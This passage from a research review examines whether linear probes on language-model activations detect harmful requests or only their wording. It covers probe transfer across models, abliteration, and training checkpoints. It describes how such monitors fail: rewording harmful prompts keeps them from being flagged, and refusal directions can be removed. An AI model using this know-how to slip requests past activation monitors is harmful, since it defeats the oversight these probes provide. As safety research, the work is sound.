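Both experiments show that the probes don't depend on the model being about to refuse, but they are weaker evidence that the probes detect harm. The original and altered models receive the same requests, so a probe that had learned the vocabulary of AdvBench would keep working just as well. Abliteration was also unlikely to damage these probes. Llorente-Saguer found a direction at the last template token, using the same method that produces the usual refusal direction, and removed it from the max-pooled states of the raw text. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages kept at least 99% of its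 length.

*Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) reports a similar result for the content of refused answers. Linear probes applied to a neutral sentence about a country predicted the average IQ the model would give for that country once jailbroken, with correlations above 0.8.

### Directions 73 degrees apart

Llorente-Saguer found a 73° angle between the max-pooled direction and the template-token direction. Each direction also worked on the other's hidden states, with AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, so the angle alone does not prove that the two directions represent different concepts.

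The two-concept explanation is that the model represents harmfulness at the tokens of the request, which max-pooling covers, and refusal at the last template token. On this account, the two directions differ because the concepts differ, and both separate the classes because harmfulness and refusal nearly always coincide in such data.

A toy model with only one concept gives the same results. Suppose a harmful request produces the hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 1) at two of its words and (0, 1) at the last template token, while a harmless request produces (0, 0) everywhere. Max-pooling over the words of the harmful request keeps the larger value of each coordinate, which gives (3, 1). The difference-in-means direction is then proportional to (3, 1) for the pooled states and (0, 1) for the last template token. These directions are 72° apart, although the requests differ only in whether they are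 harmful. Each direction also separates the classes on the other type of state, giving harmful requests a positive score and harmless ones zero.

Llorente-Saguer also removed the template-token direction from the hidden states and fitted new probes. This cut AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last template token but changed it by at most 0.02 for max-pooled states. The result adds little evidence of independence beyond the angle itself, because removing a direction at an angle θ to the difference between the class averages leaves sin θ of that difference's length, and sin 73° is 0.96. The toy model behaves in the same way. Removing (0, 1) leaves nothing at the last template token, but the pooled state (3, 1) becomes (3, 0), which still separates the classes perfectly.

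The angle between two probes is a poor measure of whether they detect the same thing. If hidden states varied equally in every direction, a probe 73° away from the ideal one would keep only cos 73°, or 29%, of the separation between the classes. Assuming normally distributed scores, an ideal AUROC of 0.99 would then fall to 0.75. The actual AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99 are much higher, so the two directions are more similar as detectors than their angle suggests.

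Llorente-Saguer concludes that these measurements do not determine whether the directions are two features or two views of the same feature. They could not, because the evaluation scored both directions only on how well they separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Testing the directions on harmful requests that the models answered and harmless requests that they refused would be more informative. Steering would be more informative still.

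The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token and a refusal direction at a post-instruction token, using 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from the chat dataset UltraChat. They found both directions in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two were closely aligned around layer 12 of 32 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* found that the directions for harm, refusal and instructions contain both overlapping and separate information across the layers of the small model Qwen3-1.7B.

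Chua and colleagues interpret the late separation as allowing an input to activate one concept without the other. But the model also predicts different things at the two tokens. At the last template token it predicts the first word of its reply, and at the last instruction token it predicts what comes next in the prompt. This difference would probably make the hidden states diverge near the output even if both depended on a single representation of harm at layer 12.

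## Tests of whether harmfulness probes read only the wording

A probe can fail to detect harmfulness even when the model represents it clearly. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, one for the harmfulness of a request and one for how closely its wording follows the style of the harmful training prompts. The harmful training prompts average (1, 3) and the harmless ones average (0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is

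w = (1, 3) / √10

The harmful average scores 3.16 along this direction and the harmless average scores 0, which puts the midpoint threshold at about 1.58. Varying harm and style separately gives four kinds of request:

| Request | Hidden state | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in the harmful set's style | (1, 3) | 3.16 | Yes |
| Harmless, in the harmful set's style | (0, 3) | 2.85 | Yes |
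| Harmful, in a plain style | (1, 0) | 0.32 | No |
| Harmless, in a plain style | (0, 0) | 0 | No |

The probe is right only when content and style agree, as they always do in its training data. Harmfulness has its own coordinate, so the direction (1, 0) with a threshold of 0.5 would classify all four cases correctly. The only reason the fitted direction mostly measures style is that the training prompts differ more in style than in harm.

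Harmful requests still score slightly above harmless ones in the same style. If each coordinate also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, the fitted direction would have an AUROC of about 0.77 within either style, compared with 0.99 for the direction (1, 0). A test that compared harmful requests in the harmful style with harmless requests in a plain style would give an AUROC very close to 1, so it would not reveal the weaker separation within each style.

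### Rewritten prompts

The experiments in *False Sense of Security* covered all four kinds of request and used seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers trained a support vector machine, a classifier fitted to separate two classes by the widest margin. Its input was the last layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

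With test prompts from the same two datasets as the training prompts, accuracy was above 98%. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset, either the BeaverTails evaluation prompts or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three other datasets. Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and questions, supplied the harmless test prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly for two of the models:

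| Model | Harmful training set | Same sources | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Across all seven models, the probes caught at most 30.5% of HarmBench and 43.4% of AdvBench, and they did no better on larger models. Probes on the first or middle layer and probes on base models failed in much the same way. On the original sources, first-layer probes reached 94 to 98% accuracy. One layer can do very little computation to work out what a request means, so most of that accuracy probably comes from something simpler, such as vocabulary or the identity of the last token.

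Naive Bayes classifiers that used only words and short word sequences were nearly as accurate as the probes on the original sources, scoring between 84 and 100% and mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on these datasets from wording alone.

To test what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their sentence pattern and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts to change the sentence pattern as well, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless.

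The content was harmless both before and after the paraphrasing, so the change in accuracy is good evidence that phrasing strongly affects these probes. The rewrites are flawed, though, because GPT-4o was told to use replacements that look or sound like the original words, and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might process such a phrase as a misspelling of the harmful one, so the probe would not be responding to sentence pattern alone.

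The paraphrase test is also one-sided because all its prompts were harmless. A probe that treated every unfamiliar phrasing as harmless would have scored 100%. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would have shown whether the probes could detect harm in a new style. The results on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that they often could not.

The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The researchers attribute this to trigger words such as "kill", though many of these prompts are also short questions, like much of the harmful training data.

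### Tests with the same alarming words in both classes

Tsatsos compared probes on four base models with text-only baselines, using both the harmful and harmless halves of XSTest. The strongest baseline counted sequences of three to five characters. Counting single words gave an AUROC of 0.679, and prompt length gave 0.508.

Tsatsos then tested the same probes and text classifiers on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal. The test used 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that the benchmark's moderation step labelled safe, and 655 that it labelled toxic. None of these prompts were used in training.

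| Classifier | XSTest AUROC | OR-Bench AUROC | Toxic OR-Bench prompts flagged | Harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – | – |

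On XSTest, where harmful and harmless prompts share the same alarming words, the probes beat the text classifier in every model and every held-out group of prompts. This makes it unlikely that the probes only count those words.

However, a probe can outperform a word counter without detecting harmfulness. A word counter trained on 450 prompts cannot use words that do not occur in them. A language model has learned from pre-training that "assassinate" resembles "murder", so a probe trained on one may respond to the other. Such a probe would still detect only vocabulary, though a much larger one. A text classifier that uses word embeddings (vectors that place related words close together) would therefore be a fairer baseline.

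On OR-Bench the probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and for Llama the two confidence intervals overlapped. At their default threshold of zero, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. They clearly respond to something that alarming requests share even when the requests are harmless. The rate of false alarms is less certain because the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation, which may have misjudged some borderline prompts.

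The thresholds also failed to transfer to OR-Bench. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19 to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, which scored lower overall than XSTest's harmful prompts.

### Why other studies report near-perfect transfer

These failures seem to contradict Llorente-Saguer, whose probes separated HarmBench prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly without being trained on HarmBench. But the two sets of results are based on different measures and different training data.

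Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but can move every harmful prompt below a fixed threshold. In the two-coordinate example, the probe misses all harmful requests in a plain style but still ranks them above harmless requests in that style. *False Sense of Security* reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, separately for each class, so a probe with low accuracy on HarmBench could in principle still have a high AUROC.

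The choice of metric is probably not the whole explanation. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set in *False Sense of Security*, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. For Llama-3.1-70B trained with ForbiddenQuestions, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts and 0.5% of the harmful ones. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, those figures would imply an AUROC of about 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and changing the threshold would not fix the probe.

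A better explanation is that the paired training datasets differ in sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions and most of BeaverTails are questions, while Alpaca is mostly commands. A probe trained to separate them can learn to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless. Such a probe would score AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless because they are mostly commands. It would also flag some of Dolly's harmless questions, which fits the results.

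In the two-coordinate example, a probe can do worse than guessing if the new harmful prompts differ from the harmless training prompts in the opposite stylistic direction. Their hidden states might average (1, −3), which gives an average score of (1 − 9)/√10, or −2.53, compared with 0 for the harmless prompts. The probe then ranks them as less harmful than ordinary requests, even though their harm coordinate is 1.

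This mismatch did not arise for Llorente-Saguer, because both training classes, drawn from AdvBench and Alpaca, and the harmful test sets consisted mostly of commands. The question-and-command explanation is still a conjecture, but researchers could easily test it by adding harmless questions to the training data in *False Sense of Security*.

The choice of harmless test prompts matters just as much. When Tsatsos compared OR-Bench's toxic prompts with harmless but alarming prompts, the base-model probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840. After Tsatsos replaced the harmless prompts with Alpaca instructions and kept the probes and toxic prompts the same, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998.

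*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much test scores are inflated when the test data comes from the same datasets as the training data. Fomin trained linear probes on 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent processes) and harmless text. When every dataset appeared in both training and test data, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin tested on each dataset using a probe trained only on the others, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

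Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising the source is enough to predict the label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source from the model's activations 89% of the time. But source recognition cannot be the full explanation, since a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained for five datasets that contain both classes. Fomin also found that 28 to 44% of the most important features in a sparse-autoencoder version of the probe depended on particular datasets. However, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) reports that those features did not causally account for the drop.

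### The same recipe on matched requests

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) brought the two kinds of result together in one experiment. Schwarz adapted Llorente-Saguer's difference-in-means probes, again fitted on AdvBench and Alpaca, and tested them on 70 pairs of requests. Each pair had one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. A language model drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them by hand.

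Across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the probes separated harmful AdvBench requests from XSTest's harmless prompts with AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999, but the AUROCs were only 0.701 to 0.860 on matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests, the probes caught 94 to 100% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69 to 99% of the legitimate ones.

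Even so, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93% of pairs. This matches the two-coordinate example with (1, 3) and (0, 3), where the probe flags both requests but usually scores the harmful one slightly higher. Here the shared coordinate probably reflects topic as well as style.

A better threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose a new one using some of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the two error rates still averaged 23 to 33%. Logistic regression and two non-linear classifiers, trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca activations, made the opposite mistake of missing harmful requests. They caught only 20 to 67% of those, though they flagged at most 21% of the legitimate ones.

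The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, while those in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40 to 80%. XSTest's difficulty evidently varies between studies. Its short questions may closely resemble the harmful examples used to train a probe if those examples were also questions, but not if they were commands like AdvBench's. The two studies also used different thresholds. A low rate of false alarms on XSTest is therefore weak evidence that a probe will not flag legitimate requests about dangerous topics.

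### The training data or the representation

*False Sense of Security* concludes that probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. The evidence supports this well for the probes it tested, but it doesn't show that the models fail to represent harmfulness, because a probe's direction depends on its training data as well as on the model. In the two-coordinate example, better training data would fix the probe without changing the hidden states.

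The researchers give a reason to think that the models have the relevant knowledge. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were safe, and the models classified 96.5 to 100% correctly on each dataset. But they used the prompts' original wording, and did not ask the models about XSTest or the harmless rewrites that had fooled the probes. So the comparison shows that the models generalise across datasets better than the probes do, but not that they can ignore misleading wording.

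A model that is asked about a prompt does extra computation before it answers, so its knowledge might not be available to a linear probe at the end of the original request. An alternative is to ask the question first and probe afterwards, and David and Fomin tried something close to this. They added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They then read the hidden state at the end of the instruction, before the model had written anything.

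On datasets left out of training, the instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose probes were already near the maximum. The gains were larger where the original probe was weak, such as on HarmBench, where the Llama probe's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.91.

Telling the model to classify the message as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, worked almost as well, with gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. The improvement therefore does not seem to come from prompting the model to judge whether the request is malicious, although naming the real categories did help at strict thresholds. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself, and their test would not show that they do, because it compared each malicious dataset with the same pool of harmless prompts.

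Schwarz tested the effect of training data more directly by training classifiers on the matched pairs themselves. The following table gives AUROCs on pairs that each classifier had not seen, with ranges over models and classifier types:

| Input | Trained on AdvBench and Alpaca | Trained on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701–0.893 | 0.980–0.995 |
| Counts of words or character sequences | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

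With matched training data, classifiers could separate harmful from legitimate requests very well using the activations, so the activations contained the necessary information and the earlier failure had another cause. Classifiers trained on these pairs also had AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. But word counts did nearly as well, so the pairs still differed in vocabulary. Legitimate requests might mention analysis or detection more often, for example. The high score for activations is therefore only modest evidence that the models represent harmfulness itself.

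The left-hand column is more informative here. The text classifiers and activation probes were trained on the same flawed data, but the classifiers were barely better than guessing on the matched pairs, while the probes did much better. The activations therefore held information that carried over to the matched pairs and that the word counts did not capture. It could be partial information about harm, or the broader knowledge of related words that may also have helped Tsatsos's probes on XSTest.

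Schwarz also fitted probes on a separate collection of 4,082 requests in 43 categories, none of them from the pairs. One method, which adjusts difference-in-means for correlations between coordinates, had AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs and ranked every pair correctly. This suggests that broader training data can largely fix the ranking, although the chat template, pooling and fitting method also changed. With thresholds set on that collection, this method and a related one still flagged 13 to 26% of the legitimate requests.

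These results are a strong reason not to train a harmfulness probe on AdvBench and Alpaca, or on any other pair of datasets from different sources. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that models represent harmfulness linearly. The evidence for that idea is also incomplete, because none of these tests showed high probe accuracy on independently written requests after the cues in the wording were removed.

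### Data that would decide

A decisive dataset has to make individual words useless while leaving the meaning clear. Four requests show how this can work:

| | A gun | An inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| How do I give … to a child? | Harmful | Harmless |
| How do I hide … from a child? | Harmless | Harmful |

Each verb and each object appears once in a harmful request and once in a harmless one. A classifier that counts single words therefore ranks exactly half of the harmful-harmless comparisons correctly, whatever weights it assigns, for an AUROC of 0.5. Detecting the harm requires combining the verb with the object. A classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words could still learn that "gun to" is harmful and "gun from" is not, so the test requests should use objects absent from the training data.

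Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a much larger dataset on a similar principle, after finding that word counts could predict the labels of many public safety datasets. They took requests from 31 public sources and had Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it, along with a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible. One harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty-pound notes, and its twin asks the same about stage money. The dataset contains about 520,000 pairs.

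While Claude wrote the pairs, a program tracked word use to keep individual words from predicting the label. For each word, it counted the pairs with the word only in the harmful request and subtracted the pairs with the word only in the harmless one. Once the difference reached 30, the program listed the word for use on the other side in later pairs. For example, "never" had appeared too often in only the harmful request, so one pair used it in both a question about trapping a worker in a debt she can never pay off and a question about helping her out of it.

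The wording was still not fully balanced after a round of corrections. The word "never" appeared only in the harmful request in 7,377 more pairs than it appeared only in the harmless one, a difference of about 1.4% of all pairs. The rules for accepting pairs also created cues. Wu and Wei rejected any pair whose harmless request contained phrases such as "without getting caught", so those phrases can occur only in the dataset's harmful requests. An automated check also flagged the labels of 5.3% of the pairs as possibly wrong, but Wu and Wei kept those pairs. Because of the remaining wording cues, a text-only baseline is still necessary on data of this kind.

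Wu and Wei trained probes on this dataset and five others. In all five model families they tested, the probes made fewer errors on larger models. A word counter's score does not depend on the size of the model, so this trend suggests the probes use something larger models compute better. The trend is not conclusive, because larger models also have longer hidden states, which may make the wording itself easier to decode.

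Researchers could settle the question by training a probe and several text classifiers on pairs like these, then testing them on pairs that other people wrote about other topics. At least one classifier should use word embeddings, to control for knowledge of related words. If the classifiers scored close to 0.5 while the probe stayed accurate, the wording features they use could not explain the probe's success. If the probe also scored close to 0.5 despite good training data, that would be evidence against a general linear representation of harmfulness in the activations it reads.

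The test should also include harmful and harmless requests in several styles, with each style equally common in both classes, and report errors at a threshold chosen beforehand. Otherwise it could miss that a probe ranks each pair correctly but still flags both requests, as Schwarz's probes often did.

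## Reusing probes across models and following them through training

A developer who replaces a model would like to keep the old probe, because a new one requires collecting activations and fitting again. Reusing a probe can also show when the information it detects emerged. If a probe fitted to a base model still works on models trained from it, that information was present before the later training.

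### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos studied four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with its reasoning model R1. He trained a probe on XSTest in each base model, then applied it to both successors at the same layer with the same weights, constant and scaling. He also trained a new probe on each successor for comparison, and measured how far the difference-in-means direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated.

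| Base model (AUROC of its probe) | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on successor | New probe on successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 |
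| | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The probe's AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 relative to the base model, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

These figures slightly overstate how well the old probes transfer, because the successors are easier to classify than the base models. The old probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than new probes trained on the same successors, which is still a small loss for avoiding retraining.

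### Why a rotation can leave the scores alone

A probe's score does not change when activations move perpendicular to its weights. Suppose that in a base model, activations average (0, 0) on safe prompts and (1, 0) on unsafe ones, and the probe has weights (1, 0). In a successor model, the safe average is the same but the unsafe average is (1, 0.58). The direction from safe to unsafe has rotated by 30°, but the average score on unsafe prompts is still 1 because only the second coordinate changed, and its weight is zero.

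A new probe could use that second coordinate. If prompts in each class scatter equally in every direction with a standard deviation of 1, the new probe separates the class averages by √(1² + 0.58²) = 1.16 standard deviations and the old one by 1. The old probe therefore keeps 87% of the available separation, which is the cosine of the 30° angle between the two probes. The same cosine rule was used earlier for probes 73° apart, and Tsatsos derives it under the same assumption about scatter.

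On the distilled models, the rule predicted that the old probes would keep 82 to 86%, and they kept 88 to 98%. They may have kept more than predicted because the rotation was partly into directions along which prompts already vary a lot for other reasons. If the second coordinate in the example had a standard deviation of 2, a new probe would reach only 1.04, and the old one would keep 96%. But the evidence for this excess comes from four models, and the instruction-tuned successors did not show it consistently.

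Tsatsos compared the safety direction's rotation with that of 38 control directions. Of these, 35 came from splitting the eight groups of XSTest prompts into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three were based on the prompt's length, whether it has a capitalised word after the first, and whether it begins with "How". Under distillation, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 split directions in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

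Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in general, not only those related to safety. Tsatsos did not test whether probes for the control labels also transfer. But if a safety probe loses so little performance after a 35° rotation, a probe for prompts that begin with "How" may well transfer too.

### The Gemma-3 exception

Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on four families of small models, applying each base model's difference-in-means direction to its instruction-tuned version:

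| Family | Rotation | AUROC, base direction | AUROC, own direction | Caught at 1% FPR, base direction | Caught at 1% FPR, own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Three model families lost little, and larger Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters behaved much like the small one. In Gemma-3, the old direction caught less than 20% of the harmful requests, and only 10% on the abliterated version. On the base model, the instruction-tuned direction caught 17.9%, while the base model's own direction caught 70.6%.

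The AUROC of 0.922 is much higher than the value of about 0.72 that the cosine rule predicts for a 73° rotation. However, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate is lower than the 37% expected if the scores followed bell curves with an AUROC of 0.922, so a few harmless requests probably received very high scores.

Model size does not explain why Gemma-3 was the exception, because the other three families were about as small. Llorente-Saguer used the same layer and the same 200 requests to fit the direction for every Gemma-3 variant, so differences in layer or requests do not explain the rotation. Each variant's own direction worked well, so the information was not lost.

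The scaling of the hidden states is a more plausible explanation. Tsatsos found that angles between unscaled directions were unstable, with cosines from 0.63 to 0.99 across data splits in a single model, because a few very large coordinates dominated them. He therefore rescaled every coordinate before comparing directions. Llorente-Saguer computed directions from unscaled states, and max-pooling favours extreme values. If instruction tuning changed a few very large coordinates in Gemma-3, the direction could have rotated substantially even though most of the hidden state changed little. Repeating the test with rescaled coordinates would check this.

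Google's instruction tuning may also have changed the model more. Tsatsos mentions an earlier study in which a sparse autoencoder trained on a first-generation Gemma base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly, while one trained on a Mistral base model transferred almost perfectly. The difference remains unexplained.

### Thresholds, updates and refusal directions

A probe may need a new threshold on a different model even if its AUROC is stable. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and between 38% and 68% on the distilled models.

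Other studies of model updates are less encouraging than Tsatsos's. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that probes mostly survived quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, but often deteriorated after fine-tuning. Probes for private information deteriorated most. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even small amounts of refusal training damaged probes built on XSTest, the dataset on which Tsatsos found almost no loss. The amount of fine-tuning is thus a poor guide to whether a probe survives, and what the fine-tuning trains the model to do may matter more.

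Directions that control refusal transfer much less well than probes. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed a refusal direction in the Llama-3.1-8B base model from AdvBench and Alpaca requests. Adding it to the instruction-tuned model made it refuse 8% of harmless requests, while adding the instruction-tuned model's own direction made it refuse 100%. Truth probes from the same base model worked on the instruction-tuned model nearly as well as its own probes, and sometimes better.

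This fits the view of Zhou and colleagues that safety training mainly connects existing distinctions to refusal. The comparison is not quite even, though, because Du and colleagues chose each refusal direction by its effect on behaviour, and the base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to guide the choice.

### Thirty-nine checkpoints of one model

Probing finished models shows only the end of each stage of training. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi (2026) followed the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), from random initialisation to the finished instruction-tuned model. At each checkpoint, they computed difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm, using 1,000 BeaverTails prompts per kind and an equal number of Alpaca instructions.

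A randomly initialised model cannot have a concept of harm. Even so, the probes did very well on some test sets at that point:

| Test set | What separates the classes | AUROC near random initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out BeaverTails and Alpaca prompts | Words, sentence form, meaning | About 0.9 or higher |
| The same prompts rewritten in other words | Sentence form, meaning, some leftover cues | 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, near the maximum for violence and privacy |
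| AdvBench and HarmBench prompts against harmless rewrites with the same structure | Mainly the harmful content | Near chance |
| The same harmful prompts against paraphrased harmless rewrites | Harmful content, sentence form | High again |

The last two test sets come from *False Sense of Security*. On the matched rewrites, AUROC rose over training, much as would be expected for something the model learns. On the original prompts, it started near the maximum and had almost no room to rise. For comparison, the researchers computed a truth direction using statements about which country a city is in. These statements offer few shortcuts because the true and false ones look alike. As with the matched rewrites, the results for this direction did not start near the maximum.

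The seven directions kept much the same arrangement throughout training. Those for violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse stayed fairly close together, and privacy stayed furthest from the rest. Part of this arrangement was already visible at random initialisation, when only shared words or sentence forms could have produced it, so it may not reflect the model's own classification of harms. All seven directions also share Alpaca as their harmless side, a problem that affected Shah and colleagues' 55 probes too.

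The directions shifted most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns to imitate example replies. Later preference training barely moved them. The shift appeared in every kind of harm, which, like Tsatsos's controls, suggests that training moved the whole activation space. Pace and colleagues do not know how many training steps separate the base model from the fine-tuned checkpoint, so the size of the shift may partly reflect the amount of training.

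They also used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished model, which normally refused about 31% of a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made its replies incoherent or, after rescaling, had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards had modest effects, and those from after pre-training had strong effects. Adding a later direction could raise the refusal rate to nearly 100%, but subtracting it lowered the rate only slightly.

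The early directions failed when the researchers added them to the finished model, but they could still have influenced behaviour in the checkpoints they came from. The model's activation space had changed a great deal in the more than 900,000 steps since then, so the failure is limited evidence about what the directions did earlier in training.

### Why an untrained model is a strong control

The high early scores are less mysterious once one considers what a random network does to a sentence. It gives each word in its vocabulary a random vector, and its attention steps mix these vectors in a roughly indiscriminate way. As a simplification, the hidden state at the end of an n-word request is then the average of the word vectors e₁ to eₙ, and a probe's score is

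w · h + b = (w · e₁ + w · e₂ + … + w · eₙ) / n + b

Each word adds a fixed amount to the probe's score, so the probe computes a weighted count of words. Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the probe can set the weight of one common word almost independently of the others. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives a similar explanation for features that scored 0.60 to 0.68 in three untrained models, where chance is 0.5. It attributes the above-chance scores to random projection, which preserves some similarities between input vectors.

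An untrained copy of the model has an advantage over a text-only baseline, which tests only the features a researcher thought to include. The copy has the same tokeniser, number of coordinates and reading position as the trained model, and the researcher fits both probes the same way, so only the weights differ. If the two probes score alike, training has added nothing that this test can detect.

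*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.) A researcher fits the same probe to B randomly initialised copies of the network and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to probes that use BERT's hidden states to detect whether a film review is positive. At every layer, the trained model's probe clearly beat guessing, but at no layer was it statistically distinguishable from the probes on random copies. The Olmo study had only one random initialization, so it could not run this test, but an AUROC of 0.9 from a single untrained model is enough to discredit the original test set.

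Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem. Pace and colleagues did this 20 times, and the mean AUROC was 0.51, as it should be. Individual runs, however, varied more and more at later checkpoints. If a share a of one shuffled group is harmful and a share 1 − a of the other, the difference between the group averages is

(2a − 1)(μ_harmful − μ_harmless) + noise

A single run with shuffled labels could be badly misleading. As training tightens the two clusters, the noise shrinks, and a 51% to 49% split in the shuffled labels can be enough to recover the original direction, or its reverse, and give an AUROC far above or below 0.5.

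A baseline probe on an untrained model does not control for the trained model's knowledge of related words, so a probe that detects only dangerous vocabulary could still easily beat the baseline.

### What successors inherit

The transfer results are good evidence that most of what these probes detect comes from pre-training. Directions from base models usually still work after instruction tuning, distillation or the removal of refusal. In Olmo, directions from checkpoints at about step 80,000 or later worked on both later pre-training checkpoints and the post-trained models. Probes for some other content also transfer. Shrivastava and Holtzman found that probes trained on base models could often predict what the instruction-tuned versions would say about occupations once jailbroken.

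A surface cue would persist for the same reason. A successor starts from the base model's weights and still has to process the same words, so it would probably still represent the difference between "bomb" and "bread", or between a question and a command. In the Olmo study, the direction computed at random initialisation did poorly at other early checkpoints but gradually reached a high AUROC at later ones. That direction could not have represented harm at initialisation, so its later success on the original prompts must come from cues in the data or from clusters so well separated that even a crude direction divides them.

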